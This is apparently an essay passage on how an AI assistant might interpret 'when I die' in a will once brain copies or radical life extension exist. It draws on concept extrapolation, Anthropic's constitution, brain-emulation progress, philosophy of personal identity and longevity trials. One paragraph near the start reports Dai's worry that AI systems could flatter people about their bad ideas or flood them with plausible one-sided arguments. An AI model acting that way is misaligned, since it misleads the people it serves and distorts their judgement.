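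Dai replied that scientists and engineers have written at least ten times as much and can check their ideas against experiments, so developers can train hard for technical ability without the system drifting into nonsense. He added that the market pays more for technical skill. Shah accepted the point about experiments in the case of systems that learn to do the research directly, but he thought the market would only continue the existing imbalance. He remained optimistic but admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism. He tried arguing that philosophy had improved the world over recent centuries faster than technology had disrupted people's values, but noted that people whose values had been corrupted would think so too.

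AI's record since 2019 mostly supports Dai's point about checking. AI models have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and computers can verify mathematical proofs. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers to philosophical questions above those of most undergraduates but below those of doctoral students. This is one person's impression, but few users would be surprised if the models were much better at mathematics than at philosophy.

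However, faster proofs don't by themselves widen the gap that Shah described, because physical inventions still require experiments. Even if thinking were 100 times faster, an invention that needs 15 years of experiments would still take years. A philosophical question that needs 50 years of thinking and no experiments would take six months. For this reason, Dai has acknowledged that AI might speed up philosophy much more than science. This requires AI to be good at philosophy, and people would still have to accept its conclusions.

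Dai also fears that AI systems could set philosophy back, which would be worse than slow progress. This could happen if they are better at producing plausible arguments, or at flattering people about their own bad ideas, than at finding the truth. Every argument invites objections and replies, so the literature on a single question could grow beyond what anyone could read in the time available. People would then be tempted to let AI draw the conclusions. For example, if a wife and a copy had separate assistants, each could receive a thousand pages of plausible arguments for keeping the house.

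### Proposals for automating philosophy

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, presents the opposing case. Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science much like the others, with overlapping methods, and that it advances through many small contributions instead of a few strokes of genius. If that is right, AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once. The post's writer still thinks Dai is more likely to be correct. A commenter on the post asks why people can formalise mathematics and scientific prediction, however imperfectly, but not philosophy.

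Even complete success might not settle what the user's instruction means. Williamson thinks that philosophers study knowledge itself rather than the word "knowledge", just as ornithologists study birds rather than the word "bird". So an automated philosopher might discover a great deal about persons and survival, and the assistant would still have to decide which of the things discovered was what the user meant by "me".

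Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and puts the odds at about 60% that people could, at least in principle, make AI systems that answer the major questions of morality correctly. One proposal starts with human philosophers grading AI systems on how well they reason, whatever they conclude. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if it is easier to recognise good philosophy than to produce it. In a debate on Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

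Another proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several superintelligent systems with different habits of reasoning, such as how much weight they give to intuition or simplicity. Developers would test which habits work best on questions with checkable answers, including forecasts and mathematics, and then put the uncheckable questions to the systems that did best. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this could fail if the answers depend on having the right intuitions. A system could forecast elections well and still be no better than the wife at judging whether her husband survives in a computer.

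The assistant's problem may be easier than philosophy in general, though. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI should find the truth more easily where it depends on people's attitudes, because one can check what someone would care about in other circumstances. What the user would have wanted after long reflection seems to depend on the user's attitudes in this way. But the most direct check would be to emulate the user thinking it over for a year, and the emulation would be another claimant to the house.

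### Extending a concept on purpose

Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, has tried to develop an engineering method for extending concepts. He co-wrote *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which starts from the idea that nearly every human concept is a bundle of features that usually occur together. When the features stop occurring together, the old label no longer fits well. The paper's term for this is model splintering, which covers both concept breakdown and trivial cases such as a car in a new colour. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

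The opening example is death, which doctors once defined as the stopping of the heart. A police AI that learned this old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons for killing their patients. A real medical classifier made a comparable mistake. It seemed to detect collapsed lungs but had learned to detect the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. An assistant that learned "dead" from death certificates could make the same kind of mistake.

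In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a small experiment using pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" printed across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". A classifier can sort these pictures by the faces or by the words, but the two conflict when it is given an unsmiling face marked "happy". Armstrong's method is for the system to detect this conflict and produce a candidate meaning based on each feature, instead of keeping only the one it happened to learn.

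The new pictures need no labels to be useful, because they show which features can separate. In the same way, nobody has to tell the assistant whether a copied user is dead. The mere existence of copies shows that a body can stop while the memories and character carry on. The assistant can then list at least two candidates:

- "When I die" means when my body stops for good. The wife inherits.
- "When I die" means when nothing with my memories and character is still running. The copy keeps the estate.

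It can now ask someone to choose, and the list makes that easier than an open question about the nature of death. It can also combine the candidates cautiously. Armstrong suggests, as an illustration, taking the logarithm of how well each candidate does and adding the results. Suppose the wife gets a share x of the estate and the copy gets the rest, and the assistant gives the bodily reading a weight of p. It then chooses x to maximise

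p × log(x) + (1 − p) × log(1 − x)

The maximum is at x = p, so with equal weights each side gets half. The logarithm rules out giving everything to one side, because it falls without limit as either share approaches zero.

Splitting the estate would probably be better than spending all of it according to one reading. Half of $600,000 would run the copy at full speed for six years, during which it might find paid work. But the assistant can't split the question of whether the wife is a widow. The method also doesn't help when the two readings imply opposite wishes. A user might have wanted the copy to run for as long as possible if it was really "me", and deleted at once if it was an impostor. Armstrong acknowledges that strictly opposed values don't combine well, and calls the cautious combination a placeholder for a fuller method.

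He also thinks no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or must fail. Some concepts have a single natural successor, as energy in older physics does in relativity. Others have several. "Hot" led to both the physicist's concept of temperature and the study of how warmth feels, and "die" also looks likely to have several successors. Armstrong's most encouraging example is the moral claim that all men are created equal, which he thinks led fairly directly to votes for women. But that took generations of argument among the people concerned, which an assistant settling an estate couldn't reproduce.

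### What Anthropic tells its models

Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models already relies on judgement for cases that nobody foresaw. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out how the company wants its general-access Claude models to behave. It generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. It keeps clear rules for cases where errors would be severe enough that predictability matters more, or where individual judgement may not be robust enough. Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles to show good judgement in novel situations.

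Askell and colleagues also take compression seriously, writing that many copies of Claude working autonomously might soon compress decades of scientific progress into a few years. They give this as a reason for Claude to be helpful, and add that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe. Caution alone would therefore not justify an assistant in freezing every doubtful estate until a court ruled.

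When a request is unclear, they want Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of what its "principals" want, reading them "neither too literally nor too liberally". Principals are the people whose instructions Claude should act on, including the user. This should prevent blunders such as slowing the copy to a hundredth of its speed. It helps less when two interpretations are equally plausible, as they may be for "when I die".

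It is also unclear who the "principal" is in this case. If the copy is the user, the assistant should follow its instructions and respect its right to make decisions about its own life. If it isn't, the copy is a third party, and the assistant should consider its interests but needn't follow its instructions. The assistant has to decide whether the copy is the user before it can defer to the user. A user could avoid this problem by naming someone in advance to make that decision, much as lawyers for cryonics clients appoint a trust protector.

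There is very little published evidence on how well models handle cases like this. Armstrong's benchmark tests whether a system can separate faces from captions, and the comparison with undergraduates and doctoral students is informal. A more useful test would give a model the same will and emails many times, with the wife telling the story in some runs and the copy in others, and count how often the model changed its answer about who gets the house.

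## Copying a mind

The running example assumes that a clinic can copy a brain, but nobody has yet copied any animal's brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on the user's diary would not qualify, however much it sounded like the user.

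### Three steps and how far each has come

Making an emulation takes three steps. First, researchers record when the neurons of a living brain fire. After the brain dies, they map the connections between its neurons. They then build a computer model with the same connections and adjust its settings until its neurons fire as the real ones did.

Mapping a brain neuron by neuron destroys it. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and human proofreaders correct the places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one.

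In 2024 laboratories finished a map of a female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In September 2026 a consortium published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which has 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Seven electron microscopes ran for more than a year to photograph the tissue. RedState's *Scientists Map the Male Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) gives 124.2 million proofread connections, while The New Indian Express's *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives more than 300 million, perhaps because it includes connections that nobody has proofread.

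Larger brains are much further behind. The table uses figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, with later results added.

| | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Most advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in about ten animals | About half | Basic movements in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All, in one female brain and one male nervous system | Tens of thousands | Feeding and grooming |
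| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre (0.2% of the brain), with 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, mostly not proofread | About a million, twice a second | Most of the cortex, with estimated wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre (under a millionth of the brain), with 104 neurons fully proofread | Tiny samples in hospital patients | All neurons in simplified form, with guessed wiring |

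The two largest models have the right number of neurons but not the wiring of any individual. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* explains that the mouse model ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections derived from databases about mice in general. The human model, from Fudan University in 2024, needed about ten hours on 14,000 graphics chips to simulate five minutes of brain activity. Its builders extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. MRI can't show single cells, so the model was not a copy of that author in any useful sense.

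### The "uploaded" fly

*We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced in March that the San Francisco company Eon Systems had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body and achieved "91% behavior accuracy". In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how this works. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events such as sugar touching a leg into signals in the matching sensory neurons, and updates the whole model brain. It then reads the activity of a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. These control direction and speed, while separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The simulated eyes barely affect what the fly does, and learning and hormones are largely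 missing.

The 91% figure probably describes the brain model without the body. Eon Systems started from a 2024 model, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of 164 predictions from that model agreed with laboratory results.

Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team showed that realistic walking is weak evidence of a copied brain. They connected a roundworm's neural wiring to a simulated fly body and trained software to link the two, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon Systems' head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that the company's fly was not a "full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

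A company could sell human "copies" with the same weakness. If the user in the running example had bought one, the assistant's first problem would be not knowing whether it was an imitation, which is a missing fact rather than concept breakdown. The assistant could ask the copy about things the user remembered but had never written down or told the clinic. One wrong answer would not prove much, since people forget things, but a long run of them would suggest the clinic had sold an imitation.

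### What AI speeds up

AI has helped most with proofreading. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that a wiring map of a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, writes that a Google tool called PATHFINDER has since cut human proofreading about 80-fold. An 80-fold cut would bring the cost of proofreading down to roughly $90–260 million, about as much as the imaging. Schons thinks a mouse map could take about five years and cost about $100 million with a newer method that swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections.

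AI can also fit models to data, but the data are scarce. A computer chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a roundworm has, but there is still no good emulation of one. Researchers don't know how to set the model's parameters because they have never recorded the whole worm as it moves. Its head swings faster than current software can follow.

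Preparing and photographing tissue takes time however good the software is. The Wellcome plan had 20 electron microscopes running for five years, so if AI had made everything else instantaneous, the project would have taken five years instead of 17. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain, so the same method would need 60,000 microscopes for five years. Since the microscopes can run side by side, the larger volume mainly makes a human map expensive. Schons extrapolates a cost of about $100 billion for the first one at current equipment prices.

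More equipment helps less with recording a living brain, because light doesn't travel far through brain tissue and electrodes damage it. In the 1980s, researchers could record about five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. They can now take about two million measurements a second in a mouse, so capacity has doubled every three to four years. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would require 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. If the trend continued, researchers would reach the mouse figure in about 47 years and the human figure in about 84.

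AI that made instrument development ten times faster would cut those times to about five and eight years. But the trend may not continue that far, however fast development goes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep complete recordings of mammalian brains extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

They propose to avoid the problem by recording and mapping small animals completely, learning how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and then applying this to large brains mapped after death. AI might be very good at finding that relationship, but someone would first have to collect the data from flies and fish. Schons calls the approach speculative. Whether it works is probably the most important uncertainty in any forecast of human emulation, because the slow recordings are unavoidable without it.

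A copy of one particular person would be harder still. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many people and therefore be generic. It might be unclear whether a generic emulation was a person, but it would not remember the user's wedding or have any claim to the user's house. A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick concludes that how closely a digital twin matches an individual depends on how completely and how often researchers can measure that individual, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

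### When a human copy might arrive

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the slow steps would take if AI did all the thinking instantly. Schons's plan has three stages (an insect or fish, a mouse, then a human), and each depends on what researchers learn from the one before. Five years is a common schedule for gathering data. The Wellcome plan allowed that long for imaging, and so does a Stanford project to build a digital twin of the human brain, described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). At five years each, the three stages would take 15 years, or seven and a half if AI doubled the speed of data collection. Seven and a half years would leave little of a compressed decade for going from a generic brain to a particular person's.

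In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecasts a century of progress in biology compressed into 5 to 10 years, with an exception for uploading, or copying a brain. He considers uploading "almost certainly possible in principle" but thinks technical and social obstacles probably put it outside that window, even with powerful AI. His optimistic forecast for biology as a whole is therefore not evidence that people will be copied soon.

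Other forecasts are mostly later than that window. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or small fish in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. That total is lower than the $100 billion for a map alone, so Schons must be assuming that equipment gets much cheaper. Schons calls these numbers optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. The exception is Eon Systems, which in March 2026 planned to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Its fly emulation gives little reason to expect an accurate mouse emulation that soon.

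A user who was 40 in 2026 would be in their early sixties at Schons's date, and between their early eighties and about 113 with the longer delays. Many people alive today could therefore die before anyone could copy them.

### Parfit's teleporter

Because mapping destroys the brain, the first copied person would probably be legally dead before the copy woke up. In the running example, the wife might then already own the house, and the copy would have to ask for it back. The copy would never coexist with the living user, but the clinic could still create two claimants by running the same file on two computers.

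The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed cases similar to both versions in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the first case, a traveller enters a scanner on Earth that records the state of every cell and destroys the body. A machine on Mars then builds an exact replica out of new matter, and the replica remembers stepping into the scanner. In the second case, an improved scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages the heart. The traveller has a few days to live and can talk to the replica on Mars, who expects to carry on with the traveller's life. The original running example is much like this second case, but with two years instead of a few days.

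In another thought experiment, which involves no machines, surgeons divide a patient's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have the patient's memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, most people would say that the patient had survived. But the patient can't be both survivors, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. It also seems odd to conclude that the patient died, when the only difference is that both halves survived instead of one.

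### What the assistant should do on each view

Philosophers have given three main kinds of answer to these cases, and they have different consequences for the user's estate.

| | Body lives for two years after the copying | Scan destroys the brain and the clinic runs one copy | Scan destroys the brain and the clinic runs two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is a living body | Wife inherits | Wife inherits | Wife inherits |
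| The user is whoever best continues the user's mind | Wife probably inherits | Copy keeps the estate | Wife inherits, because neither copy is the best |
| There is no further fact about who the user is | Depends on what the instruction was for | Depends on what the instruction was for | Depends on what the instruction was for |

The bodily view is the simplest to follow. "Keep me alive" means paying for doctors, not computers, and the copy has no authority to give the assistant instructions, although its memories make it a useful witness to what the user wanted. Deleting the copy would not kill the user, but it might kill someone else, because the copy could be a new person with the user's memories. The main objection is that if surgeons moved the user's brain into another body, most people would think the user had gone with it. Some defenders reply that a person is a living brain, which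 still rules out a software copy.

On the psychological view, a person survives as long as someone has enough of their memories, intentions and character, connected in the right way to the earlier mind. Defenders of this view need a further condition for copying, because more than one successor may qualify. Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), proposed that a person continues as their closest successor, provided no other is equally close. While the user's body is alive, it is the closest successor because it has the original brain as well as the memories, so the assistant should take instructions from the user and not from the copy. If the scan destroyed the brain and there is only one copy, that copy is the user, which means that it owns the house, it gives the instructions, and deleting it would kill the user.

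Under Nozick's condition, the user would stop existing if the clinic started a second copy in another building, because neither copy would be closer to the original than the other. The wife would then inherit, even though nothing had happened to the first copy. An assistant that followed this rule would have to monitor the clinic's computers to find out whether its client was alive.

David Lewis's *Survival and Identity* (1976) avoids this by holding that two people shared one body before the split. The words "when I die" would then have come from both people. In the original example, one has died and the other hasn't, so the assistant would have to work out which part of the house each had owned.

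On Parfit's view, once the assistant knows what happened to the body and how the copy got its memories, there is no further fact to find about whether the copy is really the user. The question is like asking whether a club that re-forms after some years, with the same name and rules, is the same club. Parfit thought that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and that it can hold to a greater or lesser degree and with more than one successor. He considered having a replica about as good as ordinary survival.

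The assistant would then have to ask what the user wanted the estate to do. If the user meant it to support his wife and pay for his own continued life, both claims have some merit, and dividing the money makes sense. The copy's wishes would be good evidence of the user's wishes at first, but weaker evidence after two years of separate experience. The same reasoning applies to deletion. Deleting one of two copies a minute after they separate would erase a minute of someone's life, while deleting the only copy would destroy nearly everything that mattered in the user's survival.

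This view fits the technology better than the others in one way, because real emulations would vary in accuracy. Parfit imagined a range of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of a person's cells, until the result is someone quite different. He argued that no single cell could make the difference between the person living and dying. Copies with 99%, 80% or 40% of the user's memories would form a similar range, but inheritance law requires a yes or no, so somebody would have to choose a cutoff. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that the lack of a deep fact about identity in strange cases doesn't show that people are wrong to care about their own survival in ordinary ones. A user who cared about being the same person, and not about having a good successor, might not want Parfit's theory applied to the will.

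The assistant can't defer to expert agreement either. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 54% leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is death, and about 27% towards survival.

### Quine's and Wilkes's doubts

All three answers treat imaginary cases as a guide to what a person is. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted this method in a 1972 review of a book on identity. He argued that people who ask what "same person" logically requires in unprecedented circumstances assume that words have a force beyond what past needs have given them. On Quine's view, an assistant couldn't settle the copying case by consulting the meaning of "die", because English speakers have never decided whether the word applies there.

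In *Real People* (1988), Kathleen Wilkes instead objected that philosophers leave too much out of their imagined cases. If people could split in two like amoebae, we would need to know how often it happened, whether anyone could predict or prevent it, and whether their society would have marriage. Without this background, Wilkes argued, we can't tell what we would say about such people, or even who "we" would be.

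Parfit replied to Quine that the cases provoke strong beliefs in most people, and that these beliefs show what people take themselves to be. The beliefs would help an assistant if they were stable, but Bernard Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970) gives reason to think they are not. Williams describes two people whose memories and characters trade places, and most readers feel that each person has moved to the other body. In his second telling of one side of the same story, someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that your memories will first be erased and replaced with another person's. Most readers still fear the torture, as if they would stay in the same body.

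With a real copying machine, people would have some of the background that Wilkes wanted, such as what a copy cost, whether the scan killed the original and how accurate the result was. Researchers could learn some of this from animals. They could train a mouse in a maze, copy its brain and test whether the emulation knew the route. If a copy of the user failed similar tests, the assistant might reasonably conclude that the user's mind had not survived, and the philosophical dispute would matter much less.

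But an accurate copy would not settle the dispute between the bodily and psychological views, because both already assume a perfect copy. The missing background would then be social, such as whether banks accept a copy's signature, whether people stay married to their spouses' copies, and whether copies usually run alone or in hundreds. Those facts would emerge only after people had lived with copies for years, so they would not exist when the first copied user's estate had to be settled. Quine's point also allows for the meaning of "die" to change. If words get their force from past needs, the need to settle such estates could eventually give the word a definite use that it doesn't have now.

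The machine's first users would therefore still have no answer, and the lack of one would now affect practical decisions. A clinic that destroys the brain would at least have to get written consent, and an assistant helping with the form could ask who should get the house, who should give instructions afterwards, and how many copies the clinic may run. The user could answer all of these without deciding whether they would survive the procedure.

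## Extending life by decades

A treatment that slowed ageing would not create a second claimant to the user's house, because there would still be only one body. In the running example, a user who was 40 in 2026 could expect to die in the 2070s. Thirty extra years would delay that until after 2100, and the user's wife would inherit only if she lived that long too. "When I die" would still mean the same thing, but the user probably gave many other instructions assuming that people live for eighty or ninety years.

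### The case for a doubled lifespan

Amodei says advances in biology might double the human lifespan, to about 150 years, in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. In January 2025 he said at Davos that this could happen as soon as 2030, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025).

He mainly argues that a doubling would continue a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, so one could expect a compressed twenty-first century to double it again. He adds that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years.

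The trend in life expectancy is weak evidence that life can be extended by decades. In a webinar held by the American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR), the economist Andrew Scott explained that most past gains came from better survival at younger ages, where survival rates in rich countries are now almost as high as they can get. Amodei concedes that slowing ageing would take different treatments from the ones that stopped children dying, but he still trusts the trend because smooth trends often combine very different advances.

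The rat drugs are better evidence, but for a 25–50% increase in lifespan, which would add 20 to 40 years to a life of 80 rather than double it. Results in short-lived animals also may not hold in people. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* mentions that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, but no treatment has done anything comparable in humans.

Optimists reply that the first treatment could be modest. Suppose a drug gives a 70-year-old ten more healthy years, and in that time researchers find another drug that adds ten more. If this continues, the patient's remaining years never run out. Enthusiasts call this "escape velocity", and it requires remaining life expectancy to rise by at least a year every year. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) discusses a debate in which the biologist David Sinclair said that medicine could extend life only modestly, perhaps by 30%.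 The bioethicist Leon Kass answered that modest successes often lead to much larger ones. De Grey agreed with Kass about this, although de Grey wants to defeat ageing and Kass wants people to resist the attempt.

Drug companies are much less hopeful than Amodei about the timing. In a video for investors in November 2026, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in less than a decade". *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* (Kalinic) reports that Eli Lilly's chief executive, Dave Ricks, thought this unlikely because randomised trials in people are the slowest part of the work. Vertex Pharmaceuticals' chairman said his company had tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds without getting one working drug from AI alone. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that Amodei had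 said in July that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress a year. This is consistent with his forecast, which starts only once AI is much more capable.

### What demographers found

The best-known case against extending life by decades is *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), by the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues. They call life extension "radical" if a country's life expectancy rises by about 0.3 years each year, the usual pace in rich countries for most of the twentieth century. Life expectancy is how long newborns would live on average if today's death rates never changed.

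Olshansky's team studied the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, together with Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. Gains in life expectancy slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. On average, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born recently in these places are expected to reach 100. The team calculated that 6% of Japanese women would eventually live to 150 if the earlier, faster pace had continued.

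The Lifespan.io article *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require 20.3% fewer deaths from all causes, and raising men's from 82 to 83 would require 9.5% fewer. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

Extending life by decades would take very large cuts in death rates, because they rise so quickly with age. In rich countries, roughly 1% of 65-year-olds die in a year, and the death rate doubles with every eight years of age. At those rates, half of a group of 65-year-olds would be dead by about 87. If medicine halved the death rate at every age, the typical member would gain only about seven years, because after eight more years of ageing the rate would be back where it was. Gaining 30 years would take a cut of about 94%. Curing cancer alone would add far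 less than that, since people saved from cancer soon die of something else.

Later studies disagree about how general the slowdown is. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, examined 450 regions of western Europe. In the tenth of regions where people live longest, men's life expectancy rose by 90 days a year in the 1990s and 77 days a year in the 2010s. In the tenth where lives are shortest, the gain fell from 129 days a year to 59. They conclude that further progress is possible, but the gains in the longest-lived regions were below Olshansky's threshold of 0.3 years (about 110 days) per year in both decades. At 77 days a year, adding 30 years to life expectancy would take about 140 years.

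*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) forecasts slower gains for people born between 1939 and 2000, and traces more than half of the slowdown to deaths under the age of five. That fits Scott's telescope, but it also means that much of the slowdown is weak evidence about how hard it is to treat ageing.

De Grey complains that Olshansky's title calls breakthroughs against ageing implausible, while the data only show what happens without them. This criticism of the title seems fair, although the paper says that its limits "are not brick walls". The biologist Steven Austad, who bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would reach 150, praised the paper and said it changed nothing about the bet. Both men had always agreed that Austad could win only if researchers found a way to slow ageing. The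 demographic data are therefore strong evidence against expecting ordinary medicine to add 30 years, but very weak evidence against Amodei's prediction of a new kind of medicine.

### Treatments in late 2026

The most ambitious new approach to reach human trials is partial cellular reprogramming, which tries to make old cells behave like young ones without turning them into a different kind of cell. In 2026 Life Biosciences began testing one such treatment, ER-100, on eye diseases. Doctors inject the eye with a harmless virus carrying three genes, and the patient takes an antibiotic for eight weeks to switch the genes on. If the genes stay active too long, cells can lose their specialized function or become cancerous. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* explains that the company chose the eye partly because any damage should stay there.

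Life Biosciences (2026) reported the first results in October, from three people with glaucoma in a Phase 1 trial that should eventually include about 18. None had a serious side effect in the first 56 days, and two did better on a standard test of their field of vision. The trial has no placebo group, and people often improve at such tests with practice, so this is weak evidence that the treatment works and no evidence about lifespan. The article *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer biologist, doubts that anyone could reprogramme a whole body without serious side effects.

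Older drugs have produced modest results in people. Rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice. In the PEARL trial, published in 2025, 114 healthy people took low weekly doses of it or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug seemed safe, and women on the higher dose gained lean tissue, but it did not significantly reduce fat around the organs, the trial's main measure.

The most advanced medicines that AI helped to design treat particular diseases. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a gradual scarring of the lungs. AI identified the protein to target and designed the molecule. In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. A Phase 3 trial began in September 2026 and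 should treat 320 patients for a year. Insilico Medicine (2026) quotes its lead investigator as expecting approval in three to four years if all goes well.

Another drug, zasocitinib, is further along, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide in early 2027 whether to approve it. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that people dispute whether AI discovered the drug, because its developers combined machine learning with physics simulations. As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

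### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Before a company can test a drug on people, it studies the drug in cells and animals and asks the FDA for permission. Three phases of human trials follow. The FDA's figures for them, as AIAIAI.FYI gives them, are these:

| Phase | People | Main question | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
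| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

If we multiply the shares, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. The company then applies for approval, and the FDA usually takes 10 to 12 months to decide. The whole path, including the laboratory work, takes 10 to 12 years, according to NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years*.

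Amodei argues that trials are slow mostly because today's drugs barely work. A company needs thousands of patients to show that a cancer drug adds two months of life, but a small trial would be enough for a drug that cured nearly everyone. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months. His argument answers Ricks well for many diseases but less well for ageing, because the vaccine trials depended on thousands of volunteers being exposed to the virus within a few months, while a healthy 65-year-old usually lives for more than twenty more years.

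American regulators have recently shortened parts of the drug approval process. In April 2025 the FDA announced plans to phase out animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs. Two months later it created a priority voucher that cuts its target for reviewing a drug to one or two months. In February 2026 the agency's leaders said that one strong main trial, rather than two, would become the default requirement. Montana went further in 2025 and allowed licensed clinics to sell treatments that have passed only Phase 1 trials.

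These changes let patients take a drug much sooner, but they do less to speed up learning how it affects lifespan, because people still age at the same rate. Regulators also approve drugs for particular diseases. If a pill for scarred lungs happened to slow ageing, the FDA could approve it after a year-long trial, and doctors could prescribe it to healthy people decades before anyone had measured how much longer it helped them live.

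### When anyone could know that a treatment adds 30 years

The same model of death rates shows what a trial could detect. Suppose researchers give a treatment to 10,000 people aged 65 and a placebo to 10,000 others.

| What the treatment does | Years it adds for a typical person | Deaths in 5 years | Deaths in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 610 | 1,470 |
| Halves the speed of ageing | About 10 | 540 | 1,180 |
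| Slows ageing to an eighth of its speed | About 30 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cuts the death rate by 94% at every age | 30 | 40 | 100 |

A treatment that made old bodies young again might produce results like those in the last row, and the researchers would see the difference within a year. If a treatment only slowed further ageing, they couldn't tell after five years whether it added ten years of life or thirty, because the gap between 540 and 500 deaths could easily be chance. After ten years they probably could, provided the effect lasted for the rest of the patients' lives.

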